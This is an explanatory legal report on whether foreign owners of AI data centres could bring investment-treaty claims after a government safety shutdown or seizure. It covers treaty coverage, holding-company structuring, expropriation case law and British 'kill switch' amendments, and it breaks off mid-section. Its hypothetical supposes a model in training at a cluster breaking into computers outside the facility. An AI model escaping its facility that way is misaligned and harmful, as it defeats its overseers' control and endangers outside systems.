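# Investor-state arbitration and the emergency shutdown of AI facilities

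## How could an AI shutdown order end in arbitration?

Investor-state arbitration, or investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS), lets a foreign investor sue a state before an international tribunal, usually for breach of a treaty. Most early claims concerned mines, oil fields, power plants and water concessions. A government that stopped or took over a foreign-owned AI facility in a safety emergency could face the same kind of claim, even if its own courts found the order lawful. No known award concerns such an order, so any answer has to rely on treaty texts and disputes in other industries.

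### From treaty to tribunal

An investment treaty is an agreement, usually between two states, about how each will treat investors from the other. The host state is the country where the investment is located, and the home state is the country of the investor's nationality. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, put the number of such treaties at more than 2,500, including the investment chapters of trade agreements.

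The promises are similar across treaties. The host state will not expropriate the investment, meaning take it or destroy its value, without paying compensation. It will give "fair and equitable treatment", which rules out arbitrary, unfair or grossly disproportionate conduct, though its scope depends on the treaty's wording. It will treat the foreign investor no worse than its own nationals in a comparable position, and no worse than investors from third countries. Many treaties add a promise of "full protection and security".

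A company can bring a foreign state before an international tribunal only if the state has consented. In most investment treaties, the state consents in advance by making a standing offer to arbitrate with any investor the treaty protects, and the investor accepts by filing a claim. The two sides need no contract, and the investor usually needs no permission from its home government. A state may therefore have consented in the 1990s to arbitrate disputes about a technology that did not yet exist. Some states make a similar offer in their domestic investment laws, as Lightfoot and colleagues point out. Not every facility qualifies for protection, depending largely on the owner's nationality and on how the treaty defines an investment.

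The tribunal normally has three members. The investor picks one, the state picks another, and the two sides agree on the president or leave the choice to an outside authority. Many cases run under the rules of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body whose chair can appoint any missing arbitrators if the parties stall. The arbitrators are mostly practising lawyers, professors and retired judges, appointed for that one case. They need not know anything about AI, and each side would bring its own technical experts.

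The arbitration would probably end long after the emergency that prompted the order. Treaties commonly require a waiting period for negotiation, often six months. The parties then file written pleadings, exchange documents and attend a hearing, and the tribunal drafts its award. A case typically takes three to five years from filing to award, and an attempt to annul the award can add a year or two.

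When an investor wins, the final award nearly always orders the state to pay compensation and leaves the government's measure, such as a shutdown order, in force. Under general international law, a state that breaks an obligation should first put things back as they were, and pay for whatever it cannot restore. But after several years of arbitration there may be no business left to restore, and tribunals are reluctant to tell a government to repeal a law or reissue a permit. The ICSID Convention also requires its member states to enforce only the "pecuniary obligations" in an award, meaning the sums of money. Many newer treaties limit tribunals to awarding damages or the return of property, and let the state pay instead of returning it. Interim orders during the case are a partial exception to this focus on money.

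A state cannot easily avoid paying an award. ICSID members must enforce an ICSID award much as they would a judgment of their own courts. For other awards, the investor asks a national court for recognition under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on foreign arbitral awards. If the state refuses to pay, the investor can seek to seize its commercial assets in other countries. The state also cannot defend itself against the claim by citing its own statutes, because domestic law does not excuse the breach of a treaty.

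Lightfoot and colleagues found relatively few investor-state claims by technology companies so far. The claims involved ride-hailing, internet domain management, cryptocurrency, 5G networks and aerospace, and the finished cases had mixed results. Most of the claims did not concern new regulation, but one recurring complaint was about bans or exclusions on national security grounds, which are fairly similar to a safety shutdown. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei, for example, filed a claim against Sweden in 2022 over its exclusion from the country's 5G networks. Technology companies can already bring claims this way, and Lightfoot and colleagues predict more of them as regulation grows. Two of the three work for Cooley, a law firm with an interest in such work, so their forecast may be slightly biased.

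### A gigawatt cluster and four orders

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips for weeks or months. A training cluster is a data centre, or a linked group of them, whose chips work together on that job. From the outside it looks like any other data centre. The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper on the regulation of the industry, describes a data centre as a structure with a hall for computing equipment, plus the electricity supply, cooling and security systems that keep the equipment running. A training cluster also has a very fast network between its chips, which lets thousands of them act as a single machine. Developers save copies of a half-trained model at intervals, so a run that stops can usually resume from the last copy. A short stop therefore mainly delays the work, although delay is harmful when the chips are ageing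 and competitors are still training.

Suppose a foreign company has built a 1-gigawatt cluster called Larkfield. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Larkfield would far exceed the thresholds at which Britain plans to regulate data centres, which are 10 megawatts for sites that serve only their owner's needs and 1 megawatt for others. A local subsidiary holds the land, the permits, the grid connection and several hundred thousand chips, which together cost tens of billions of dollars. The foreign parent owns the subsidiary, trains its own models at the site and rents spare capacity to other developers.

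One night the government's technical advisers report that a model in training at Larkfield has broken into computers outside the facility. Nobody can yet say how far it has got. The government has four orders to choose from:

- **A 30-day halt.** The operator must stop the chips for thirty days and may then restart them. The company keeps everything it owns and loses a month of work and rent.
- **An open-ended halt.** The operator must stop until the government is satisfied that restarting is safe. The company still owns Larkfield, and still owes its lenders, staff and power suppliers, but cannot tell anyone when income will resume.
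- **Permanent closure.** Larkfield may never operate again as a training cluster. The company keeps title to the site and can sell the chips or look for another use for the building.
- **Seizure.** The state takes possession or control of the facility, its hardware or the models stored there. A company might still hold paper title to machines that it can no longer enter, use or sell.

In practice, a government could move gradually from one of these to another. It might renew a 30-day halt eleven times, or leave an open-ended halt in place until the chips are obsolete, without ever deciding to close the site. That possibility makes the open-ended halt the hardest of the four to classify in law. Seizing only the models raises a different difficulty, because the state could copy the files and leave the originals and all the chips where they were.

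### The British "kill switch"

Britain's Parliament has already received a proposal for a version of this power. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the country's rules on the computer networks behind essential services and extends them to large data centres. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed adding "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that eleven MPs and Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, supported the plan.

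NC12 would not have handed a minister the switch directly. It would have allowed later regulations to do so, and those regulations could let the Secretary of State order a shutdown only in an "AI security or operational emergency". For that, the minister needed reasonable grounds to believe three things together:

1. Something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant network or information system.
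2. An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously.
3. The compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lenient standard, as it probably has to be in an emergency. A minister could act on good evidence, turn out to be wrong, and still have complied with the clause. An arbitral tribunal would apply a different test.

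Read literally, the second condition does not cover a model that is still in training. Sobel defined "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to providers and operators of essential services. The model in training at Larkfield is available to neither group. It could break into the electricity grid's computers and the minister would still have no power to act, unless another system that had already been released also played a part. Control AI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said the amendment would help where the government believed that superintelligent AI was under development on British soil, according to Computer Weekly, but the definition does not clearly cover that case. The duties to prepare, however, did cover data centres used for training. Their operators would have had to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure channel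 to the minister and run regular emergency exercises.

After giving a direction, the minister had to lay a report with the direction and the reasons for it before both Houses as soon as practicable, and within seven days at most. The minister also had to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. NC12 did not make the direction depend on a vote or set an expiry date for it. Before a data centre could restart, its operator would have had to go through incident reporting and put measures in place to prevent a recurrence. In Larkfield's terms, this is an open-ended halt.

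An operator would have committed an offence by failing to carry out its duties to prepare or the steps required before a restart. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing that offence, had committed it or might be about to, the government could close the premises, turn off the systems or take any other action needed to control the risk. It then had to give the operator written notice with reasons and tell it of its right to apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones, and order compensation.

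But Sobel attached that right to the enforcement powers, not expressly to the original shutdown direction. Read strictly, NC12 offered a route to compensation to an operator whom the minister suspected of breaking the rules, and stated none for an operator who obeyed the direction at once. This looks like a drafting accident, though it would matter because English courts do not generally award damages just because a government decision was unlawful. A foreign owner who obeyed would therefore have had good reason to consider a claim under an investment treaty instead. NC12 also left the amount of compensation entirely to the court, with no rule for valuing a cluster that had been shut down.

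On 16 June 2026, the Commons considered NC12 alongside many other proposals (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The bill finished its Commons stages that day and went to the Lords without the clause. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were calling for the same kind of emergency powers.

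The government turned them down within days. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, gives the fuller reason that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if the same systems remained available, or were developed, elsewhere. This objection concerns effectiveness, not cost or legal liability. It is a decent argument against cutting off British access to a model that runs in another country, but a much weaker one against shutting down a cluster on British soil, where a halt would stop the computation itself, at least until the developer moved the work abroad.

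On 12 October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that frontier AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own and that the government was drawing up plans for incidents in which they cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He also said that ministers were considering how the bill could better address "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for instance through near-miss reporting.

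A government amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* summarised its purpose as understanding how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to come. Elle Smith (2026) read it far more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece opposing the clause. She argued that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run their own tests, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. On her account, a developer could be covered as a "critical supplier" simply because a British energy company or data centre used its model. The regulations that will determine the clause's practical reach do not exist yet, but even on Smith's reading it would let ministers investigate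 and test AI systems without giving them the power to stop a cluster.

The bill is still not law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords will take it up again on 7 December, according to *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026). On 30 November, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His government has not yet said what legal power it would use if that control were lost.

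### Which existing powers could stop a cluster?

The powers that could stop a building are mostly old and general. Laws written with AI in mind tend to restrict products.

Britain's broadest emergency power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption of energy supplies or communications, the government may make temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities. The regulations may also allow property to be requisitioned or confiscated "with or without compensation", but that wording would not stop an arbitral tribunal from awarding compensation. They lapse after 30 days unless the government makes new ones, and much sooner if Parliament does not approve them. The Act could therefore support a 30-day halt at Larkfield or a seizure if the incident was serious enough and the regulations were proportionate to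 it.

The cyber bill's powers are narrower. For ordinary breaches, the communications regulator, Ofcom, could inspect data centres, direct interim security measures and impose daily fines, but the UK government lists no power to shut down a site. Part 4 of the bill also provides for directions in the interests of national security. Ministers might argue that such a direction could require a dangerous system to be switched off, though NC12's supporters evidently wanted a more explicit power.

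In August the government proposed adding "vendor-related directions", modelled on the power it used to remove Huawei equipment from British 5G networks. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers could order organisations, including data centres, to stop buying from a supplier or to disable or remove equipment already installed. They could also forbid recipients to discuss the order. Although the directions would target suppliers rather than facilities, if one supplier had made most of Larkfield's chips, an order to disable them would effectively halt the cluster.

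In the United States, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is unusually well suited to halting a foreign-owned cluster. It lets the President declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad, and then prohibit the use of property in which a foreign national has an interest. If Larkfield were in Texas, such an order could halt it indefinitely. The owner would keep title, because the Act allows outright confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the country. However, a runaway model trained in Texas might not count as a threat from abroad, and the Act would not apply to a cluster with only American owners.

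Washington has also restricted a model directly. Hansard records that in the June debate the MP Chi Onwurah cited the US government's recent decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. That measure limited who could use a product and did not apply to the data centres. China's 2023 rules on generative AI similarly let regulators order a provider to suspend a service.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to an AI-specific emergency power. It applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission can ask a model's provider to comply with its obligations under the Act, or to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at the level of the Union, the Commission can also ask for measures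 to reduce risk. A provider that refuses any of these requests risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission might argue that reducing the risk includes pausing a training run. But Article 93 gives it no authority over a data centre as such, and none to take possession of anything, so a developer ordered to withdraw a model from the European market could still keep its European data centres running.

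## Which foreign-owned AI facilities does a treaty protect?

Before a tribunal can decide whether a shutdown order broke a treaty, the owner has to show that the treaty applies. The investment must be of a kind the treaty covers and be located in the host state, and the owner must have the nationality of the other treaty country. A large data centre should easily meet the first two requirements. Nationality is the main obstacle, because American companies own many of the biggest projects abroad and the United States has no investment treaty with several of the countries where they are building.

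### Is a training cluster an investment?

Most treaties define an investment with a long, open-ended list of assets. Lightfoot and colleagues point out that Germany's 2008 model treaty covers "every kind of asset". The 2008 treaty between the United States and Rwanda is a little stricter, because the asset must have the characteristics of an investment, such as a commitment of capital, an expectation of profit or an assumption of risk. Its examples include companies, shares, loans, construction contracts, intellectual property, permits and leases, and these cover nearly everything at Larkfield. A few treaties, including the one between Mexico and China, use a closed list, which may not include an unusual asset such as a trained model. Many treaties also protect only investments that complied with local law from the start, so an owner who lied about the purpose of the site to get planning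 permission could lose protection.

Claims at ICSID have to pass a second test. The ICSID Convention covers disputes arising from an investment but never defines the word, so tribunals have had to do it themselves. Their usual starting point is *Salini v. Morocco*, a 2001 decision on a claim by two Italian companies that had built a stretch of motorway. Under the Salini criteria, an investment has:

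- a contribution of money or other assets
- a certain duration
- an element of risk
- a contribution to the host state's economy

Larkfield's owner has put tens of billions of dollars at risk and planned to run the site for years. Tribunals generally look at the planned duration, so a halt in the first month should not matter.

The host state's best argument would be that the facility does too little for its economy. Opponents of data centres complain that they create few permanent jobs for the electricity and water they use, according to *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A cluster that trains models for customers abroad is especially open to that complaint. But the construction work, local taxes and grid payments would probably be enough, and some ICSID tribunals have dropped the requirement to benefit the host economy. Tribunals outside ICSID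 tend to consider only contribution, duration and risk. Any treaty claim against India would go to one of those tribunals, since India has never joined ICSID.

### Data centres and remote services

Treaties normally protect only investments in the host state's territory. A data center there clearly meets this requirement. A company that sells access to a model over the internet from servers in its own country will find it harder to meet, because a tribunal may see the company as an exporter. In *Apotex v. United States*, a Canadian drug maker had done preparatory work in Canada to meet American rules. The tribunal held that Apotex made its products in Canada and merely exported them, so it had no investment in the United States. An AI company with foreign subscribers and no foreign premises is in much the same position.

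A company that works mostly from abroad can still qualify for protection if it has a modest local presence. In *SGS v. Philippines*, the claimant provided most of its services outside the country, but the tribunal was satisfied by its liaison office in the Philippines, which employed several people and coordinated much of the work. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, argues that a remote AI platform may also qualify if the host state required a licence or local servers. Laws that force foreign companies to keep data on servers in the country may therefore give those companies the investment they need to sue.

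The territorial test also rules out most foreign customers. Companies abroad that had built products on Fable 5 presumably lost business when the United States withdrew foreign nationals' access to the model. But in *Bayview v. Mexico*, a tribunal rejected a claim by American irrigation districts because the treaty did not protect investors whose investments were "wholly confined to their own national States". A claim by a foreign company that only sent queries to a model at Larkfield would probably fail for the same reason. A foreign developer that had leased a hall there for five years and installed its own chips would have a much better case.

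### Who owns which layer?

Tribunals often treat a project as a single investment even if some of its parts would not qualify alone, so if one company owned everything at Larkfield, it would hardly matter whether a power contract qualified by itself. But owners often split a data centre among several companies. One may hold the land, another the equipment and a third the intellectual property, while banks and bondholders supply much of the money. Quinn Emanuel advises checking treaty cover separately for each company and each asset.

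The land and the building are the easiest parts of a facility to classify as protected investments, since almost any treaty covers ownership or a long lease. Almost any treaty also covers many permits and grid-connection rights, which can be worth as much as the building because a data centre without power is worth very little. The chips are ordinary physical property, but if a leasing company owns them, the claim for their value normally belongs to that company and not to the operator.

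A long-term power contract should count as part of the whole project, though on its own it might look like an ordinary commercial purchase, which some treaties exclude. Loans are less certain to qualify. Many treaties list them as investments, but some leave out short-term credit or set a minimum term, so a bank cannot assume it is protected just because its borrower is.

Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, are the hardest layer to classify. Lightfoot and colleagues think that software, source code and data could all qualify under broadly worded treaties, but no published award has decided whether data is a protected investment. Many legal systems do not treat data as property, and people have their own rights over personal data. The case for protecting weights is somewhat stronger, because the developer spends heavily to create them and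 guards them as a trade secret. But Larkfield's parent might well own the weights in its own name and keep copies in several countries, and it is unclear whether a copy stored at Larkfield would by itself be an investment there.

### Treaties and real projects

Data centres accounted for more than 20 per cent of the world's greenfield investment (investment in new facilities) in 2025, according to UN figures that Eftekhar cites. Investment treaties cover only some of the largest data centres. The United States has 39 bilateral investment treaties in force, none of them with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India or the United Kingdom, according to *United States of America* in the public treaty database of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

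American companies often use Dutch subsidiaries, but Dutch treaties fill few of these gaps. UNCTAD's *Saudi Arabia* and *United Kingdom* show no investment treaty with the Netherlands. The Netherlands signed one with the UAE in 2013, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Encouragement and Reciprocal Protection of Investments* gives no date for its entry into force. India's treaty with the Netherlands ended in 2016 and does not cover a data centre built now, though investments made before it ended keep their protection for 15 years, as Both ENDS's *India terminates bilateral investment treaties (BITs)* explains.

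| Host state | Project | US investment treaty | Dutch investment treaty | Other treaty partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Microsoft, $15.2 billion | None | Signed, not in force | Singapore, Luxembourg |
| Saudi Arabia | xAI, 500 megawatts (announced) | None | None | Singapore, Luxembourg, Japan |
| India | Google, $15 billion | None | Ended in 2016 | Singapore, Japan |
| United Kingdom | Microsoft, $30 billion (pledged in 2025) | None | None | Singapore, Hong Kong |
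| Argentina | OpenAI and Sur Energy, up to $25 billion (proposed in 2025) | In force since 1994 | In force since 1994 | United Kingdom, UAE |

Of these five host states, only Argentina has a treaty under which an American owner could sue directly. American companies used it repeatedly after Argentina's 2001 financial crisis. OpenAI would still need its own investment in the Argentine project, such as a shareholding or a long lease. An agreement to buy computing from the site's owner might not be enough.

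An agreement with "investment" in its name may not allow investors to bring claims. The United States and Saudi Arabia have had a trade and investment framework agreement since 2003, but agreements of that type mainly set up talks between officials. The free trade agreement between the United States and Australia has a chapter on investment but gives investors no general right to sue.

Foreign owners of data centres in the United States have the same difficulty. Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX were among the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, but neither Japan nor the UAE has a treaty that would let its investors sue the US government. In 2024 two state-backed funds, Singapore's GIC and Canada's CPP Investments, agreed to join the American company Equinix in a venture of more than $15 billion to build large data centres in the United States. If the government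 shut one of them, GIC could bring a claim under Singapore's free trade agreement with the United States. CPP could not, because the current North American trade agreement allows investor claims only between the United States and Mexico. A president who used the emergency law to freeze foreign-owned property would therefore often be acting against owners with no treaty claim.

### A treaty through a third country

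An owner whose home country has no treaty with the host state can often gain protection by holding the project through a company in a country that does, because many treaties decide a company's nationality by where it is incorporated. The treaty between Saudi Arabia and Singapore, in the text published by WTI, protects any company "incorporated, established or registered" under Singapore law. An American developer could own its Saudi cluster through a Singapore company, which could then bring any claim. Saudi Arabia might still contest jurisdiction. It told ICSID in 1980 that it would not submit disputes about "acts of sovereignty", and it would surely describe an emergency shutdown as one.

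The Netherlands has long been a popular home for such companies. TNI's *Dutch Bilateral Investment Treaties* (2023) counted 75 Dutch treaties in force, mostly with countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. It found that up to 40 per cent of investment from the Netherlands to its treaty partners passes through shell companies. TNI campaigns against these treaties, but commercial law firms describe much the same practice as prudent planning. White & Case's *Server wars*, an alert on data-centre disputes, tells investors they can generally arrange their holdings to get treaty protection "in almost any jurisdiction". Quinn Emanuel advises clients to structure early, give the holding company real business, and record the commercial reasons for the arrangement.

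Both firms sell this advice, and the White & Case alert ends by praising the firm's own arbitration practice. The alerts are decent evidence of what data-centre owners are hearing from their lawyers, but weaker evidence of how a tribunal would rule.

Suppose Larkfield is in Britain and has an American parent. If the parent owns Larkfield directly, it has no investment-treaty claim and would have to rely on the British courts. Adding a Dutch holding company would make no difference, because Britain has no investment treaty with the Netherlands. A Singapore holding company could help, because Britain has had an investment treaty with Singapore since 1975 and in December 2024 joined the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement under which Singapore investors can bring claims.

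If Larkfield were in Argentina and had a Saudi parent, the parent would have no claim of its own, because Saudi Arabia has no investment treaty with Argentina. If the parent had held the local subsidiary through a Dutch company from the start, the Dutch company could sue under the Dutch treaty for the fall in the value of its shares in the subsidiary. That claim would cover the land, chips and permits, because the subsidiary owns them. It would not cover model weights that the Saudi parent had kept in its own name, or a loan that the parent had made directly to the subsidiary. An American parent could sue under the United States' own treaty with Argentina, so it would not need the Dutch company, although it might want a second possible claimant.

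The Dutch route may also narrow. Mondaq (2019) reported that in 2019 the Dutch government published a new model treaty that gives investors less protection, and obtained the European Commission's permission to renegotiate existing treaties, including the one with Argentina. UNCTAD's *Argentina* still lists the 1992 text as in force.

### When the holding company fails

Some treaties contain a denial-of-benefits clause, which lets the host state refuse protection to a company that outsiders own and that has no substantial business in its supposed home country. The mining company Pac Rim lost its treaty claim against El Salvador because of such a clause. Its Canadian parent had moved a subsidiary from the Cayman Islands to Nevada, and the subsidiary then sued as an American company under the trade agreement between Central America and the United States. The tribunal found that the subsidiary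 did too little in the United States to qualify. The CPTPP has a similar clause, so a Singapore company that held Larkfield would need substantial business in Singapore to use that agreement. Many older treaties, including most Dutch ones, have no such clause.

Timing also limits treaty protection. A company may choose a holding structure partly for that protection, but if it restructures once a particular dispute is foreseeable, a tribunal can reject its claim as an abuse of process, also called an abuse of rights.

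The best-known example of a company moving an investment to an affiliate covered by a treaty is *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia*. On 29 April 2010 (Dorsey & Whitney 2016), the Australian government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. A Swiss company in the Philip Morris group then owned the Australian business, and Switzerland had no investment treaty with Australia. In 2011 the group transferred the business to Philip Morris Asia in Hong Kong, which did have a treaty with Australia. Australia enacted the packaging law on 21 November 2011, and Philip Morris Asia filed its claim the same day, according to IISD's *Corporate restructuring and abuse of rights*.

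The tribunal dismissed the case in December 2015 without deciding whether plain packaging had breached the treaty. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia*, the tribunal found that the main, and perhaps only, purpose of the restructuring was to gain treaty protection for a claim against this law. The company's other business reasons did not persuade the tribunal. Under the tribunal's test, a dispute is foreseeable once there is a reasonable prospect that the state will adopt a measure that could lead to a treaty claim. Australia still spent four years in arbitration over whether the claim could proceed.

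It is far too late to set up a Singapore company on the night the advisers report a breakout at Larkfield. The position of an owner in Britain who restructures today is less clear. MPs have debated shutdown powers, but the government has so far rejected those powers, and general debate is probably not enough to make a dispute foreseeable. If ministers published a bill that let them halt large training clusters, a holding company set up the next month would look much more like the one in Hong Kong. A clear announcement well before the power exists could therefore stop some owners from acquiring treaty rights at the last minute, but it would not affect owners who already have them.

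### Consent without a treaty

Few domestic investment laws offer arbitration as freely as most treaties do. UNCTAD's *Investor–State arbitration under investment laws* (2025) examined 132 national investment laws and found that about 17 per cent consent to arbitration in advance, while another 31 per cent let the state decide case by case. UNCTAD counted 99 known cases that invoked such laws, about nine in ten of them against developing economies. In 39 of the 99, the investor relied on such laws alone. Pac Rim continued its case under El Salvador's investment law after losing its treaty claim, but eventually lost on the merits.

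Argentina's RIGI regime, created by a 2024 law, promises thirty years of stable tax, customs and currency rules to approved investments of at least $200 million in eligible sectors, which include technology. If talks fail to resolve a dispute, the project company can take the state to arbitration under its choice of ICSID, International Chamber of Commerce or Permanent Court of Arbitration rules. A cluster approved under RIGI could therefore have a route to arbitration even if its owner's country had no investment treaty with Argentina. The claim would be based on the promises in the RIGI law, so it would not automatically include every protection a treaty offers.

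In the Gulf, where American owners have no treaty of their own, a contract may be the more realistic protection. A developer with enough bargaining power can ask the government to accept arbitration in the investment agreement and to promise compensation for a shutdown. It matters who signs, because Gulf data-centre projects often involve state-owned companies, and a contract with one of them usually binds only that company, while a ministry would order the shutdown.

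## Would a halt or a seizure count as expropriation?

Once a treaty applies, an owner who has lost the use of a data centre will often plead expropriation first, because a successful claim normally brings the full market value of whatever the state took. A seizure of Larkfield would probably count as expropriation unless it was very short, but a temporary halt probably would not, even if it cost the owner a lot of money.

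### Direct and indirect expropriation

In a direct expropriation, the state takes title to, or possession of, an investor's property. An indirect expropriation leaves title in place but removes substantially all of the investment's value or use. Older treaties often cover indirect expropriation in a single phrase. The 1975 treaty between Britain and Egypt, quoted in ICSID's *Wena Hotels Ltd. v. Arab Republic of Egypt* (2000), restricts "measures having effect equivalent to nationalisation or expropriation" in the same way as expropriation itself. *The Neglected Public Interest in Investor-State Dispute Settlement* (Nedeva, 2024) notes that an indirect expropriation can consist of several laws and regulations that together cause the loss.

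White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* applies the distinction to AI, classifying the outright seizure of local servers as a direct measure and an order that effectively destroyed their value as an indirect one. At Larkfield, then, only the seizure could be a direct expropriation, and the two halts and the permanent closure could at most be indirect ones.

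### Why a justified taking still costs money

Investment treaties typically allow expropriation if the state acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and pays compensation. The tribunal in *LETCO v. Liberia*, a 1986 case that Nedeva cites, applied similar conditions to nationalisation and also expected the government to point to a law authorising it.

A government that seized Larkfield to contain a dangerous model should have little trouble showing a public purpose, but tribunals do check. In *ADC v. Hungary*, a dispute over Budapest airport, the tribunal required "some genuine interest of the public" and found that Hungary had not shown one. Larkfield's owner might make the same complaint if the government kept the cluster long after the danger had passed and used it to train its own models. The owner could also allege discrimination if a similar, locally owned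 cluster kept running. Due process is harder to provide in an emergency because the order may have to come before any hearing. A prompt review afterwards would help, and the treaty between Britain and Egypt expressly gives the owner a right to one.

A government that expropriates property must pay compensation even if it has a good reason, treats everyone alike and follows a fair procedure. Meeting those conditions allows it to take the property, but not to leave the owner bearing the cost. For example, a state can force a family to sell its house to make way for a useful railway, but the family should not have to fund the railway alone. In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica*, the state had taken a coastal estate to protect its wildlife, and the tribunal held in 2000 that this environmental purpose did not reduce the duty to pay. Under a separate rule, the police powers doctrine, some protective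 regulation may not count as expropriation at all.

### How much, and for how long?

To find an indirect expropriation, tribunals usually look for the loss of all or nearly all of the investment's value, or of the owner's control over it. Control includes running the business day to day, directing its staff, receiving its income and being free to sell it. A fall in profits is not enough. Under the 2008 treaty between the United States and Rwanda, a measure's adverse effect on value does not by itself prove an expropriation. Lightfoot and colleagues think that a sweeping ban on an online platform could deprive its owner of enough value to support a claim.

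The loss must also last. The *Wena* tribunal took its test from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which required that the owner lose "fundamental rights of ownership" and that the loss be "not merely ephemeral". Treaties rarely set a minimum duration. The trade agreement between Canada and the European Union, for example, lists the duration of a measure as a factor but doesn't say how long is enough.

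### Sixteen months in Canada, a year in Egypt

S.D. Myers, an Ohio company, treated waste contaminated with PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. In the 1990s it set up a Canadian affiliate to find customers whose waste it could treat in Ohio. It could offer lower prices than its main Canadian competitor because most of Canada's PCB waste was in Ontario and Quebec, thousands of kilometres from the competitor in Alberta. In October 1995 the American authorities agreed to let the waste in from mid-November.

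On 20 November Canada's environment minister banned the exports with an emergency order, citing a significant danger to the environment and human health. A few weeks earlier, one of her officials had advised that nobody could show that such a danger required closing the border. The ban lasted about sixteen months by the tribunal's count. In July 1997 an American court decision closed the US border to these imports, so the company had about five months of trade instead of the twenty it would have had without the ban.

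The company brought a claim under NAFTA, the North American trade agreement then in force. In 2000 the tribunal found that Canada had imposed the ban largely to protect its own waste companies. This breached Canada's promise of equal treatment and, in the view of two of the three arbitrators, its promise of fair treatment. But the tribunal rejected the expropriation claim. Expropriation usually involves a lasting loss of the owner's ability to use its economic rights, and this closure was temporary. The tribunal wrote that "an opportunity was delayed." Canada had also gained nothing from the closure and had not transferred the company's property to anyone else. The tribunal accepted that a partial or temporary loss might amount to expropriation in other circumstances.

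Canada still had to pay for the other breaches. The *Second Partial Award* (Schwartz, Chiasson and Hunter, 2002) set the compensation at CAN$6.05 million plus interest. About CAN$5.3 million of this was for income lost to competitors, and CAN$750,000 was for the delay and the shortened time to do the remaining work.

Wena Hotels, a British company, held leases of more than twenty years on hotels in Luxor and Cairo from a state-owned Egyptian company. The companies argued over rent and repairs. On the evening of 1 April 1991, when the state company expected Wena's senior staff to be at home for the Ramadan meal, its employees stormed both hotels and forced Wena out. A lawyer for Wena told the police that about 150 people had attacked the Cairo hotel, some carrying sticks. The police investigated but did not return either hotel to Wena.

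Egypt's chief prosecutor ruled the seizures illegal, and Wena recovered the Cairo hotel after nearly eleven months and the Luxor hotel after nearly thirteen. By then the state company had auctioned much of the Cairo hotel's furniture and fittings, and the tourism ministry had withdrawn that hotel's operating licence. Wena's managers testified that they never ran the Cairo hotel again.

Egypt argued that the loss had been ephemeral. The tribunal disagreed, because Egypt had allowed a company under its effective control to hold the hotels illegally for nearly a year and return them stripped of much of their contents. Wena claimed £45.7 million, mostly for lost profits and opportunities, which the tribunal considered too speculative. It awarded Wena what it had invested, about $8 million after deductions. Almost ten years of compound interest, plus legal costs, brought the total to $20.6 million.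 In 2005 another tribunal, interpreting the award at Wena's request, described the deprivation as total and permanent, even though Wena had returned to the Luxor hotel and stayed there until 1997.

S.D. Myers was shut out for longer than Wena, so duration cannot explain the different results. Canada closed a border but left the company in charge of its plant, its staff and its Canadian affiliate, whereas Egypt let a state company occupy and run the hotels. An order to stop Larkfield's chips looks more like the Canadian ban, and a government takeover looks more like the Egyptian seizures. The Canadian comparison is imperfect, however, because S.D. Myers could keep its Ohio plant working on other waste, while a halt would leave all of Larkfield idle.

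### When a short halt does lasting damage

Much of the PCB waste still needed disposal when the border reopened, but AI hardware loses value over time. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, which tends to lower the rent customers will pay for older ones.

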